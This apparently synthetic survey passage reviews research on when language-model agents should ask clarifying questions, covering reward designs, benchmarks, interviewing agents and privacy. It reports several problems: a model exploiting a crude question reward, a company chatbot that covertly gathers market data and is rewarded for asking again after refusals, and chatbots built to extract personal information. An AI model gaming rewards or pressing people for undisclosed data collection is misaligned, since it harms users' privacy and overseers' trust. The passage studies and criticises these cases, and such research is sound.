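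Rewarding each question separately gives the model more to learn from, but the model can exploit a crude reward. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a question full credit if the simulated user needed any hidden sentence to answer it. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met 65% of the hidden requirements in writing tasks, up from 50%. Annotators preferred its questions to those of OpenAI's o3-mini by 62% to 20%, although they had been told to favour questions that inspire further thought. One of its questions for a teacher planning maths lessons begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework". The simulated user could answer because it had the expert procedure for the task, but a real teacher might have come to the assistant to ask the same thing.

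InfoPO needs no list of hidden units. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a question by how much the reply affects what the model does next. They calculate the probability of the model's next action twice, once with the user's reply and once with "No information found" in its place:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})}$$

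Here *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y<sub>L</sub>* are the tokens of the next action, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the conversation so far, *o<sub>t</sub>* is the reply and ∅ is the placeholder. Suppose the user says they want to fly on Tuesday and the model then searches for Tuesday flights. If the reply raises the probability of each token in that search from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If the model was just as likely to run that search without the reply, the reward is zero.

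This reward matters most when all of the model's attempts at a task score about the same, which leaves ordinary GRPO with nothing to compare. Early in training, this happened in 31% to 81% of the groups of attempts, depending on the model and the test. With Qwen3-4B, InfoPO averaged 0.481 across three sets of tasks, compared with 0.416 for the best rival training method. When Kong and colleagues removed the reward for completing the task and kept only the information reward, the average fell to 0.319, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326.

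The reply to a question can change what a model does without improving the result. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each conversation once with the question and once without, and rewarding the difference in outcome. This amounts to training on the value of information for that particular model. CLEAT was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative at judging whether instructions were missing something.

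## PersonaCUABench, where agents must ask or act

Before an agent books a flight or sends an email, it has to decide whether to act on what it knows about the user or ask first. A chatbot that guesses wrong about which laptop a user wants can correct itself in its next message, but an agent may not be able to undo a wrong guess once it has paid for a ticket.

Suppose an agent has narrowed a request down to two flights and is 70% sure which one the user wants. Booking the right flight is worth 10 points and booking the wrong one is worth nothing. If the agent books now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. If it asks first and gets a sure answer, it will earn 10. The value of information is the difference, 3 points, so the question is worth asking if the bother to the user is less than 3 points. If the right flight were worth only 1 point, that limit would be 0.3.

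The expected information gain is 0.88 bits in both cases, because it depends only on the probabilities.

### A rule for when to ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this comparison into a rule for language-model agents. The agent gives each hypothesis θ a probability *b*(θ), and each action *a* has a usefulness *U*(θ, *a*) if that hypothesis is true. Acting now is worth

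$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

and a question *q* that costs the user *c* has the net value

$$\text{Net}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

Here *y* is a possible answer and *b<sub>y</sub>* is the belief state after it. The agent asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a positive net value. The numbers come from a language model, which writes out its probabilities, predicts the user's reply under each hypothesis, and re-estimates the probabilities after each possible reply. To keep this manageable, the agent asks only yes/no or multiple-choice questions.

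The agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or one of 15 diseases for 10 points. It also predicted which of three flights a user would choose, given five earlier choices, and shopped online using a request with details removed. Dong and colleagues compared the rule with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Each table cell gives the rule's score, then the best alternative's, after subtracting a penalty for the questions asked. The guessing score combines ten animal games with one diagnosis.

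| Task | GPT-4.1, cost 0.01 | GPT-4.1, cost 0.05 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost 0.01 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 14.14 / 14.40 | 9.07 / 8.30 | 7.38 / 5.96 | 4.05 / 3.79 |
| Flights | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.21 |
| Shopping | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The rule's leads are small, but it spares developers the trial and error of finding the best alternative, which differs from cell to cell. It also leads to more questions when the stakes are higher. At a penalty of 0.05, Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions about animals and 7.0 about diseases, although there were far more animals to choose from.

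The paper's headline result is a lead of 1.36 points in Gemini's guessing games at a cost of 0.05. The appendix gives different scores for the same condition, shown in the table, and they put the lead at only 0.26.

The rule asked too many questions when the penalty per question was higher. At a penalty of 0.20, Gemini finished with −0.96 points, whereas asking nothing would have left it at zero. The model probably overestimates the value of an answer. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes/no question can raise the chance of a correct guess from 1% to at most 2%, so it is worth 0.01 points. At a penalty of 0.05, the rule should therefore stop before its first question, even though seven questions that keep halving the list would lose 0.35 points and win a full point. In one sample game, however, the agent valued its first question at 0.26. Such overestimates made up for the rule's lack of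 look-ahead when the penalty was small, but lowered the score when it was large.

### Value of information against information gain

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the scoring rule by comparing an agent called REVOIR, which asks according to value of information, with a copy that uses expected information gain instead. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini, the two gave about equally good answers, but the copy asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. It kept asking until it was certain, even when more certainty no longer improved the answer.

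REVOIR also accounts for the chance that the user will correct a wrong answer. If mistakes are easy to correct, the agent can find out what the user wants by acting. This is less attractive when a mistake is hard to undo, as with booking a non-refundable flight. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation to reach a score of 0.57, while the copy needed 6.9 to reach 0.58.

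In a second test, the agents cooked in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But REVOIR's prompt included descriptions of other users, and without them it satisfied about 50%.

### MINT, which asks about gaps that would change the plan

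An agent can ask fewer questions by first checking which unknowns matter to its plan. In *MINT*, Fang, Imani and Lan (2026) tested this idea in games and a simulated rescue, where the agent meets unfamiliar objects that might, for example, block its way or bring a reward or a penalty.

MINT builds a tree of the object's possible effects, dividing them first by kind and then by strength. At each branch, a trained neural network estimates how well each action would turn out and how uncertain that estimate is. If one action is clearly best despite the uncertainty, MINT stops dividing that branch. It then merges all branches that lead to the same action, which removes differences between objects that don't affect what to do. A language model writes a yes/no question to separate the remaining actions.

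In a modified version of Pac-Man, MINT scored 434.9 on average with 6.8 questions per game. A method that asked an expert for the right move whenever it was unsure scored 422.1 with 27.1 questions. The scores are too close to separate the two methods, but MINT asked only about a quarter as many questions. In the rescue test, a drone using MINT reached a hidden second target in 95% of runs, compared with at most 11% for language models that planned alone and could not ask questions. Another language model with full knowledge of the environment answered MINT's questions, so the tests provide little evidence about asking people for their preferences.

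### Who bears the cost of questions

Both the rule and REVOIR require someone to set a penalty for asking a question. The right penalty may depend on what else the user is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks, where a question about one task takes attention that another may need. Asking right away is less attractive if the agent can search for the answer itself or continue other work while it waits.

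The benefit of a question also varies between users. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a population with two groups whose preferences are opposite, although individuals may depart from their group on some points. The agent asks about *k* of a user's *n* preferences and guesses the rest. If *B* guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B$$

Suppose there are ten preferences, 95% of users belong to the majority, and everyone agrees completely with their own group. If the agent asks nothing and assumes everyone is in the majority, majority users get a utility of 10 and minority users get 0, for an average of 9.5. Asking one question would reveal the user's group and give everyone 9. An agent that maximises average utility therefore asks nothing, and gets all ten preferences wrong for one user in twenty.

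Giving more weight to the worst-off users can justify asking more questions. Park and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and a penalty of 0.3 per question. Four questions gave the highest average utility. As they increased the weight on inequality, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

More concern for inequality doesn't always lead to more questions, though. If individuals depart from their group at random, then unless the agent asks about every preference, a user may still disagree with all its remaining guesses. A policy that optimizes only for that worst case gains nothing by asking. The model also assumes that every user finds questions equally tiresome and that the agent knows how common each preference is.

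### The same task from different people

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that operate a web browser serve different people equally well when those people ask for the same thing. It has 74 tasks. In 38 of them the agent collects information from live websites, and in the other 36 it takes an action, such as ordering food or sending an email, on a replica of a real site.

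GPT-5.6-terra plays 44 simulated people, four for each of 11 subject areas: an expert, an older person, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. Each simulated person receives the original instruction and a personal profile, then writes the request in their own words. The agent sees only this request and may ask up to five questions. Nine models attempted every task five times, once for each of four simulated people and once with the original instruction, for a total of 3,330 runs.

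Completion is the share of the original instruction's requirements that the agent met. The simulated users also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Who made the request | Completion | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 | 4.04 |
| Expert | 0.504 | 3.59 |
| Practical user | 0.445 | 3.33 |
| Young adult | 0.414 | 3.42 |
| Older person | 0.402 | 3.10 |

Average completion for the four groups was 0.441, a drop of 36%, and every model lost between 28% and 45%. Some of this drop is not the agents' fault, because tasks are always scored against the original instruction. One expert asked for a draft reply, and the agent failed the task because it did not send the draft. One older user asked for a gym nearby instead of the three businesses named in the instruction, and the agent failed every requirement even though it found a suitable gym.

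Li and colleagues looked for the main cause of the drop in each of the 1,230 runs where a model scored lower than it did with the original instruction.

| Main cause | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on what the user had raised but got it wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The user had asked the agent to stop before the final step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early without being asked to | 9.7% |
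| The agent ignored something the user had raised | 2.1% |

Most of these runs therefore went wrong after the user had supplied the information. In one, a user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. This suggestion met three of the four requirements, and the user rated it 2 out of 5.

The 17.1% understates what good questions could do, because it counts only runs in which the user had left out every requirement the agent missed. On information tasks, 45.7% of the runs that lost points missed at least one such requirement, so better questions could have recovered some points in nearly half of them. The 59.9% also includes requests that the agent misread, and a question might have prevented some of those mistakes.

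The split between the two causes is uncertain too. A language model judged whether the user had raised each requirement, and two human annotators agreed with it 85% to 88% of the time. But the model judged that the user had raised the requirement in 83% of cases, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. The percentages also count a run that lost a tenth of a point the same as one that lost everything.

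### What the agents asked

The agents asked 609 questions in the main experiment. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the repetition was reasonable, because agents often asked for confirmation from users who wanted to review an action before it went ahead. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them were about an omitted requirement.

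Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they then met it in only 24 of 53 cases.

The simulated users were partly responsible. They added details that were not in the task in 78% of their answers and contradicted the task in 9%. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent completed the task without asking.

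### Forcing the agent to ask

Li and colleagues then reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. It asked on 100% of the simulated users' requests, up from 38%, but completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be chance. On information tasks, users had mentioned 76% of the requirements by the end of the original runs and 74% by the end of the new ones, so the extra questions did not uncover more requirements.

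The timing may have been unhelpful, since the agent had to ask before opening any pages. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that the value of a clarification should, in theory, depend on when the agent asks. For example, an agent that has seen the booking form knows which details it needs.

Forcing the agent to ask questions seemed to do harm when the request was already complete. On action tasks with the original instruction, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because five tasks went from success to failure and only one went from failure to success. In all five, the simulated user added a condition that was not in the instruction, such as confirming by message before hiring someone, and the agent followed it.

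Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer never makes an agent worse off on average if the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best of the same set of actions. Their proof assumes that answers come from the distribution the agent expects, which isn't true when an agent trusts invented answers. Real people usually know which year they want to travel in, so the same questions might be more useful if real people answered them.

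Showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile did not restore completion either. Completion fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the rise could be due to chance. The agent mainly changed the length of its answers. It gave experts longer answers, and they were more satisfied. It gave older users shorter answers that met fewer requirements, and their completion on information tasks fell by 0.070.

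These interventions show that, for one model on these tasks, it isn't enough to require a question or to provide background about the user. They don't test an agent that chooses its questions by value of information. Such an agent would often have decided not to ask.

### Where questions paid off

Questions were more useful in customer service, where the simulated users started with a general goal and gave details only when asked. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks. Agents allowed only one to three questions kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions.

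The study also measured how much of the user's attention the questions took. Each question counts as 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if the agent could have avoided it. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any other model. GPT-6 Astra can therefore ask useful questions when the user is holding back information the task requires.

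Zhang and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Dong and colleagues' rule, which estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs rather than how much it would improve the result. It did not reduce the demand on users' attention, which was 30.7 on a 100-point scale compared with 29.5 for agents that could ask freely, and it earned slightly less reward. Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the demand to 13.7 on average. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers and its own findings cut it further, to 12.0, with little loss of reward.

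## YIELD and RPS, where the agent interviews for someone else

An agent that orders dinner asks questions to get the user the right meal. A recruiter, a journalist or a judge asks on behalf of an institution, and the person who answers may not benefit. Recruiters flooded with AI-generated applications already use chatbots to interview candidates, typically at the screening stage, according to The Vindicator's *Your next job interview could be with an AI bot* (2026).

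In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) use the term "information elicitation agent" for a program that interviews a user on someone else's behalf. Such an agent sets the agenda itself, whereas an ordinary assistant follows the user's agenda and succeeds when the user's task is done. At any point in the interview, many different questions could lead to something worth knowing.

There may also be no list of facts to find. In *NewsInterview* (2024), an earlier simulation, a language model played a journalist and earned a reward for each item of information it got from a simulated source. The researchers could count these items because a language model had summarised them from the source's answers in an existing interview. The list therefore omitted anything the original journalist had failed to draw out.

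A recruiter's question about relocating and one about coffee or tea can each have an expected information gain of 1 bit, so that measure can't determine which to ask. Value of information separates them only if the answers could improve a decision, such as whom to hire for a job in another city. An oral historian recording an astronaut's memories has no such decision to make but still has to choose the next question.

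### Learning from human interviewers

YIELD is a collection of 2,281 real conversations between people, in which one side questions the other. It contains about 26 million tokens.

| Setting | Conversations | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Oral history | 1,383 | NASA's Johnson Space Center, returned Peace Corps volunteers, the US National Archives |
| Court | 621 | US Supreme Court arguments, 2014–2023 terms |
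| Academic research | 148 | Transcripts that researchers have made public |
| Journalism | 129 | Voice of America, Wikinews |

The conversations average 171 turns, compared with 13 in MultiWOZ, the collection of booking tasks used to test DialogGRPO. But the court material is a poor model for questioning witnesses, because Supreme Court justices question lawyers, who are there to argue a case.

De Lima and Yang describe an interview as a POMDP, the framework that older dialogue systems used. The hidden state is everything the respondent knows, thinks or believes. It is impossible to list every such state and give each a probability, so they replace the belief state with the language model's internal representation of the recent conversation. The planner is therefore a black box, although its mathematics comes from explicit planning.

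For the reward, a program counts the names, events and similar items in each reply that nobody has mentioned before. Each question is then credited with its own reply and, at a discount, with everything that follows:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} 0.9^k\, r_{t+k}$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the number of new items in the reply to question *t*. In one training example, an interviewer asks a former US national security adviser whether others had held the post under the same president. The reply contains two new items, but *G* is 18.6, so most of the question's credit comes from later replies. The adviser would probably have given some of those replies whatever the interviewer had asked at this point.

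The count also favours answers that list facts over answers that give opinions or explanations. Replies in oral histories contain 1.6 new items on average, while replies in academic interviews, which often ask for opinions, contain 0.3. An interviewer may score nothing when a respondent explains why a policy failed, but ten points when a respondent lists ten holiday destinations. De Lima and Yang call the reward intentionally minimal.

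They trained three small models in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate all interviewer turns equally. The reinforcement learning version gives more weight to turns whose *G* was higher than a separate estimate of it. Both methods train only on the recorded interviews.

### What training on YIELD changed

In the tests, each model read five turns of an unseen interview and wrote the interviewer's next one. De Lima and Yang compared the models' turns with the real interviewers' turns on several measures.

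*Conformity* covers the length of the turn and *perplexity*, which measures how well the model predicts the real interviewer's words. A perplexity of 11 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens.

*Progression* measures how far the conversation moves on. A program converts each turn *t* into a list of numbers, *u<sub>t</sub>*, that represents its meaning, and compares it with the *k* turns before it:

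$$P_t = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \gamma^j \left(1 - \cos(u_{t-j}, u_t)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \gamma^j}$$

The score is near zero if the turn repeats what came before, and rises as the turn's meaning moves away from it. The tests used *k* = 5 and γ = 0.5, which gives the immediately preceding turn just over half of the weight. Conversations with their turns shuffled at random score highest, so a higher score isn't always better, and the aim is to come close to human interviews.

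The *turn-length ratio* is the average length of the respondent's turns divided by the average length of the interviewer's. Good interviewers tend to have a high ratio because they say little and get long answers.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on oral histories.

| Measure | Real interviewers | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 18.9 | 42.9 | 11.6 | 12.6 |
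| Perplexity | – | 30.4 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Progression | 0.755 | 0.653 | 0.743 | 0.734 |
| Turn-length ratio | 3.19 | 2.22 | 3.67 | 3.60 |

Training made the models sound much more like human interviewers, and the two training methods gave similar results. The turn-length ratio adds little to this evidence. The respondents' turns came from the transcripts, so a model could raise the ratio by writing shorter questions without getting anyone to say more.

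The prompted models were also at a disadvantage because they received the same instructions, written for an oral history interview, in every setting, including court. The instructions also encouraged the models to restate what the respondent had said from time to time, which makes turns longer.

Crowd workers preferred the prompted models' questions. Three workers rated each of 100 excerpts on five scales from 1 to 5, and the prompted models came first on every scale, with averages from 4.07 to 4.25. Averages ranged from 3.71 to 3.97 for the real interviewers and from 3.45 to 4.01 for the trained models. De Lima and Yang think the workers rewarded fuller questions, and note that the trained models' ratings were closer to the real interviewers'.

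That counts in favour of training only if the goal is to imitate human interviewers, and their turns are not always worth imitating. In one excerpt, a NASA veteran had just talked about the hard times in the space programme, and the interviewer replied that things worked out very well. The reinforcement learning model asked whether there was a time when he realised the programme was taking off. Either response might have led to a good story, but nobody answered the models' questions, so we can't tell from the study which models would obtain more information.

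### Eleven models choose different questions

If the institution has no list of facts to find, the agent relies on the language model's judgment about what to pursue. De Lima and Yang later tested how much that judgment varies between models, in the study that introduced the coffee example.

Eleven models each judged whether 142 short arguments about 71 controversial topics, such as school uniforms, were worth pursuing for someone interested in a given topic. Every argument was paired with every topic, which made 10,082 judgments per model. Each judgment was scored by the probability of a "Yes".

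Most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.20 and 0.60, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Phi-4-mini agreed least with the others, and its correlation with any of them never exceeded 0.22. One of the arguments was that a multi-party system could make it harder to reach a majority. All 11 models scored it at 0.84 or higher for someone interested in multi-party systems. For someone interested in opposing collectivism, Llama 3.3 70B scored it at 1.00 and all three Qwen models scored it at about zero.

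Each argument belongs to only one topic, so 70 of its 71 pairings are with a topic it wasn't written for. The low correlations may therefore mostly reflect disagreement about loosely related information. Such disagreement still matters in an open-ended interview, where the interviewer often has to decide whether to follow up a remark that seems irrelevant.

De Lima and Yang then simulated 100-step interviews. At each step, the model scored seven views that the respondent might hold, four on the current topic and three on other topics, and the agent pursued the highest-scoring one. The simulated respondent had a 50% chance of confirming it.

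Choosing at random covered 32.9 topics per interview. Phi-4-mini covered 23.4 and stayed on a topic for 3.35 steps on average, while Qwen2.5-14B covered 44.7 and stayed for 1.76. Every model had the same instructions and selection rule, so an institution that changes its language model could get a much broader or narrower interview without intending to. Offering more views at each step made the interviews broader for all three models tested this way, but Qwen2.5-14B still covered the most topics.

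Some models also learned to avoid repetition, but only with explicit instructions. Qwen2.5-14B gave views similar to ones already confirmed an average score of 0.82 when the prompt left out the earlier answers. The average fell to 0.26 when the prompt included those answers and said that repeated information was less valuable. With a neutral prompt, including the earlier answers made almost no difference. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not mark down repeated views even when told to.

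The simulation leaves out how questions are worded and anything a real respondent might volunteer. It also doesn't measure whether a broad interview is more useful than a deep one, which depends on what the institution wants.

### Respondents who hold back

In *RPS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study people who know the answer but may prefer not to give it, unlike a simulated respondent who answers at random. *RPS* divides what a person knows into positive, neutral and negative information. People usually volunteer positive information, which reflects well on them or helps their case. Whether they mention neutral information depends on the conversation. They tend to withhold negative information, which could damage their reputation or legal position, unless someone asks directly.

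The test, IELegal, uses 1,000 Chinese criminal cases, plus 1,000 versions of them in which a language model added plausible detail. An agent playing a lawyer interviews a simulated defendant for ten rounds. In one case, a man punched another in a dispute over an unpaid fee. The punch and the injury are listed as negative, and the debt as positive because it helps explain his motive. The boundaries between these labels can be arbitrary. The time, ten at night, is listed as neutral, but the fact that it happened at night is listed as positive because darkness might make witnesses less reliable.

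For Reinforcement Prompt Selection (RPS), the designers wrote a small pool of prompts based on established legal interviewing practice. Each prompt describes a different style of questioning, from open-ended invitations to checks on specific details. Before each turn, a small neural network reads the conversation and the facts recovered so far, then picks a prompt for a language model to use in writing the question. People can therefore see which style the agent chose, but not why.

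During training, the network's reward is the proportion of the remaining gap that each answer closes:

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_{t-1}}$$

Here *d<sub>t</sub>* is the distance between what the agent has learned by round *t* and the true facts of the case. The agent receives a reward of 0.25 for an answer that reduces the distance from 0.8 to 0.6, and the same reward for one that reduces it from 0.2 to 0.15. Without the division, it would receive very little for late discoveries.

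By the end of the interviews, RPS scored higher than all the alternatives on both sets of cases. A version in which a language model wrote its own strategy before every turn did worse than fixed prompts based on legal practice. In this test, choosing between human-written strategies worked better than letting the model plan freely.

But the score is weak evidence that RPS uncovers secrets. It compares each fact the agent obtained with the closest true fact and averages the similarity. An agent that learned only the time and place could score very well, because facts it never obtained don't lower the average. Wang and colleagues also don't report how much of the negative information each method recovered.

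The simulated defendant is unusually cooperative too. It is instructed to answer honestly whenever a question directly concerns an unfavourable fact, and one prompt in the pool tells the agent that clients tend to behave this way. A real defendant might lie, refuse to answer or end the interview.

### Chatbots that ask on a company's behalf

A defendant usually benefits from telling a defence lawyer the whole story, but customers have less reason to help a company gather market information. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commodity exchange whose chatbot answers a question about the price of iron ore and then asks whether the customer has been following stock levels. The exchange could use the replies to improve its pricing models, but the chatbot doesn't tell the customer that.

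The ProChatIP system adds a small model that decides at each turn whether to ask for the information the company wants or only answer the customer. During training, the model earns 2 points for obtaining the information and loses 1 if the customer refuses. It earns 1.5 points for not asking on the turn after a refusal, but loses 2 if it keeps waiting after that. After a one-turn pause, asking again therefore loses fewer points than waiting, even if the customer is certain to refuse.

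The researchers compared ProChatIP with a language model prompted to plan how to get the information. Simulated customers knew the answer and had instructions about when to refuse. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Obtained the information | Company's questions refused or ignored | Customer's questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o mini | 85.8 | 50.3 | 99.4 |
| ProChatIP with GPT-4o mini | 87.4 | 24.6 | 98.7 |
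| Prompted GPT-5.2 | 86.0 | 34.3 | 92.5 |
| ProChatIP with GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 17.5 | 76.4 |

Better timing halved the share of questions that customers refused or ignored. But with GPT-5.2, the chatbot left nearly a quarter of the customers' own questions unanswered. ProChatIP's conversations were shorter, but each ended as soon as the company had its information, so this doesn't show that customers got help faster.

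The study's measure of user satisfaction doesn't count customer questions that go unanswered. It averages a rating of how naturally the company's questions fit the conversation with a score for how rarely customers refused to answer them. ProChatIP with GPT-5.2 therefore gets 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for the prompted version. ProChatIP also did best when six people tried the systems, but they were playing customers with assigned questions.

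### Privacy and consent

The main objection to such agents is that they can get people to reveal what they would prefer to keep private. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, a randomised trial with 502 people. Chatbots built to collect personal data got some from more than 90% of participants, compared with 24% for a voluntary form. The form appeared before the conversation began, so its timing may explain part of the difference.

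Participants also judged the risk poorly. They saw the chatbot that seemed supportive as the least risky of those built to collect data, and they trusted it about as much as an ordinary chatbot. A low refusal rate like ProChatIP's is therefore weak evidence that people are happy to share the information.

Some institutions have good reasons to ask for information people would rather not give. A lawyer can't prepare for evidence the client has hidden, and a journalist may need to press an official who avoids a question. The case for asking is weaker when the person doesn't know who wants the information or can't safely refuse. Huang and colleagues condemn using their method to collect private data or sensitive corporate information, though a trader's knowledge of stock levels could easily be commercially sensitive.

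As safeguards, De Lima and Yang suggest restricting the agent's questioning strategies, filtering questions before they reach the respondent, and collecting no more data than necessary. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), researchers told the interviewer to avoid confidential details and to ask for general or anonymised answers where necessary. Such instructions help only if the operator wants to follow them. Zhan and colleagues found that the models' built-in safeguards did not stop a determined operator, which supports De Lima and Yang's call for human monitoring and outside oversight in sensitive settings.

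Respondents also need to know who is asking and why. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) recommends settling disclosure and ways to opt out before the interview starts. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a study of psychiatric interviews, the consent form explained the aims and made clear that the interviewer was an AI system and not a therapist or physician. But the researchers could not fully specify in advance where a free-form interview would lead. Open-ended elicitation generally has this problem, because without a list of questions, people can't know exactly what they are agreeing to discuss. Disclosure can also omit what happens to the answers. Participants in the software engineering study used their own ChatGPT accounts, and their instructions did not explain in detail how the platform might keep their data or use it for training.

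Because consent at the start can't cover everything, people need a clear way to decline during the interview. Participants in the psychiatric study could skip any question or withdraw without giving a reason or affecting their usual access to services. A job applicant may not feel free to do the same with a recruiter's chatbot. To respect a refusal, an agent would also have to drop the subject, but ProChatIP's rewards encourage it to try again.

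People can also remove details after an interview. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some participants could then edit their transcripts freely, and others also saw suggestions from an AI tool that highlighted identifying details. The suggestions reduced the number of these details by 41% without a significant loss in the quality of the answers. With free editing alone, the number rose by about 3% because some people added information, yet both groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy. Among those who used the tool, the quarter who had revealed the most identifying details removed 36% of them, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the fewest.

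## Learn-to-Ask and clinic studies with real people

DialogGRPO learned from replies generated by a language model, but *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. Its method, Learn-to-Ask, trains a language model on logs of pharmacists questioning patients. The trained model, a black-box planner, now runs in a live medical service.

### Learning from what the pharmacist found out

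Most training methods need a simulated user because they have to know how someone would reply to a new question. Learn-to-Ask doesn't need the reply. It compares the new question with what the pharmacist in the log went on to find out:

1. Wei and colleagues cut a recorded conversation at some point.
2. A language model reads the rest and lists the important facts the patient had not yet given. If there are none, the right decision is to stop.
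3. The model in training sees only the conversation up to the cut. It writes a question and decides whether to continue or stop.
4. A grader, also a language model, compares the question with the list.

The question's grade, *R<sub>a</sub>*, is 1 if it asks precisely for something on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 otherwise. The decision's grade, *R<sub>s</sub>*, is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

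$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a) + \Omega$$

where β sets how much a good question counts and Ω covers matters such as format and length.

Suppose a patient mentions a cough, and the pharmacist then learns that it has lasted three days, that it brings up phlegm and that the patient has no fever. If β is 1 and Ω is 0, asking about phlegm earns 2, "Tell me more about the cough" earns 1.5, and asking about the patient's job earns 1. Stopping right after the patient mentions the cough earns 0. Once the patient has given all three facts, only stopping earns a reward.

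The list covers everything the pharmacist learned later, so the model can ask about fever before phlegm without losing credit. Ordinary imitation would train it to copy the pharmacist's order.

But the list contains only what came up in the conversation. If the pharmacist forgot to ask about allergies, the model gets no reward for a precise question about them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their model picks up such habits, including the pharmacists' tendency to finish in three to five exchanges. They also keep very general facts, such as whether the patient is pregnant, off the list, because the model could otherwise collect rewards by asking everyone the same thing. But pregnancy affects which medicines are safe, so the service needs another way to make sure patients are asked about it.

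Wei and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,600 conversations and tested them on 400 others. The table gives the percentage of questions that exactly matched the list and the percentage of finished conversations in which the model correctly stopped.

| Method | Precise questions, 7B | Correct stops, 7B | Precise questions, 32B | Correct stops, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 13 | 16 | 13 | 52 |
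| Imitation of the pharmacist | 8 | 74 | 11 | 87 |
| **Learn-to-Ask** | 41 | 93 | 37 | 88 |

The larger model learned when to stop almost as well from imitation as from Learn-to-Ask, so for that model the advantage of Learn-to-Ask is better questions. Without the grade for stopping, the smaller model stopped correctly only 2% of the time. Wei and colleagues say that multiplying the two grades consistently works slightly better than adding them, but adding them gave the larger model a slightly higher total reward.

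These scores measure agreement with pharmacists. No patient answered the model's questions, so a question could score well and still confuse people.

### Learn-to-Ask in live use

The live service, Medication AI Assistant, asks thousands of users a day about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. All eight researchers work for Alibaba Group and call the service their own production system, but they don't name the business that runs it. They trained its model on more than 100 times as much data as they used in the experiment above.

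For four weeks, some users talked to the new model while a control group talked to the model it was replacing. The paper reports that the new model obtained complete information in 93% of cases and that 88% of its questions were good. It gives no results for the control group, so these figures don't show whether the new training helped.

The only comparison with a figure is of purchases, which followed conversations 1.87 times as often as in past data from a parallel service staffed by people. The two services may have had different users or offered different products. A purchase also doesn't show that the medicine was suitable, and an assistant that recommended something too early might sell more. Wei and colleagues say in their abstract that the model performs better than human experts, but in their conclusion that it performs comparably. The purchase figure can't establish either claim.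 They also state that their research involved no human subjects, although they tested the model on the service's users.

### AMIE's interviews with 98 patients

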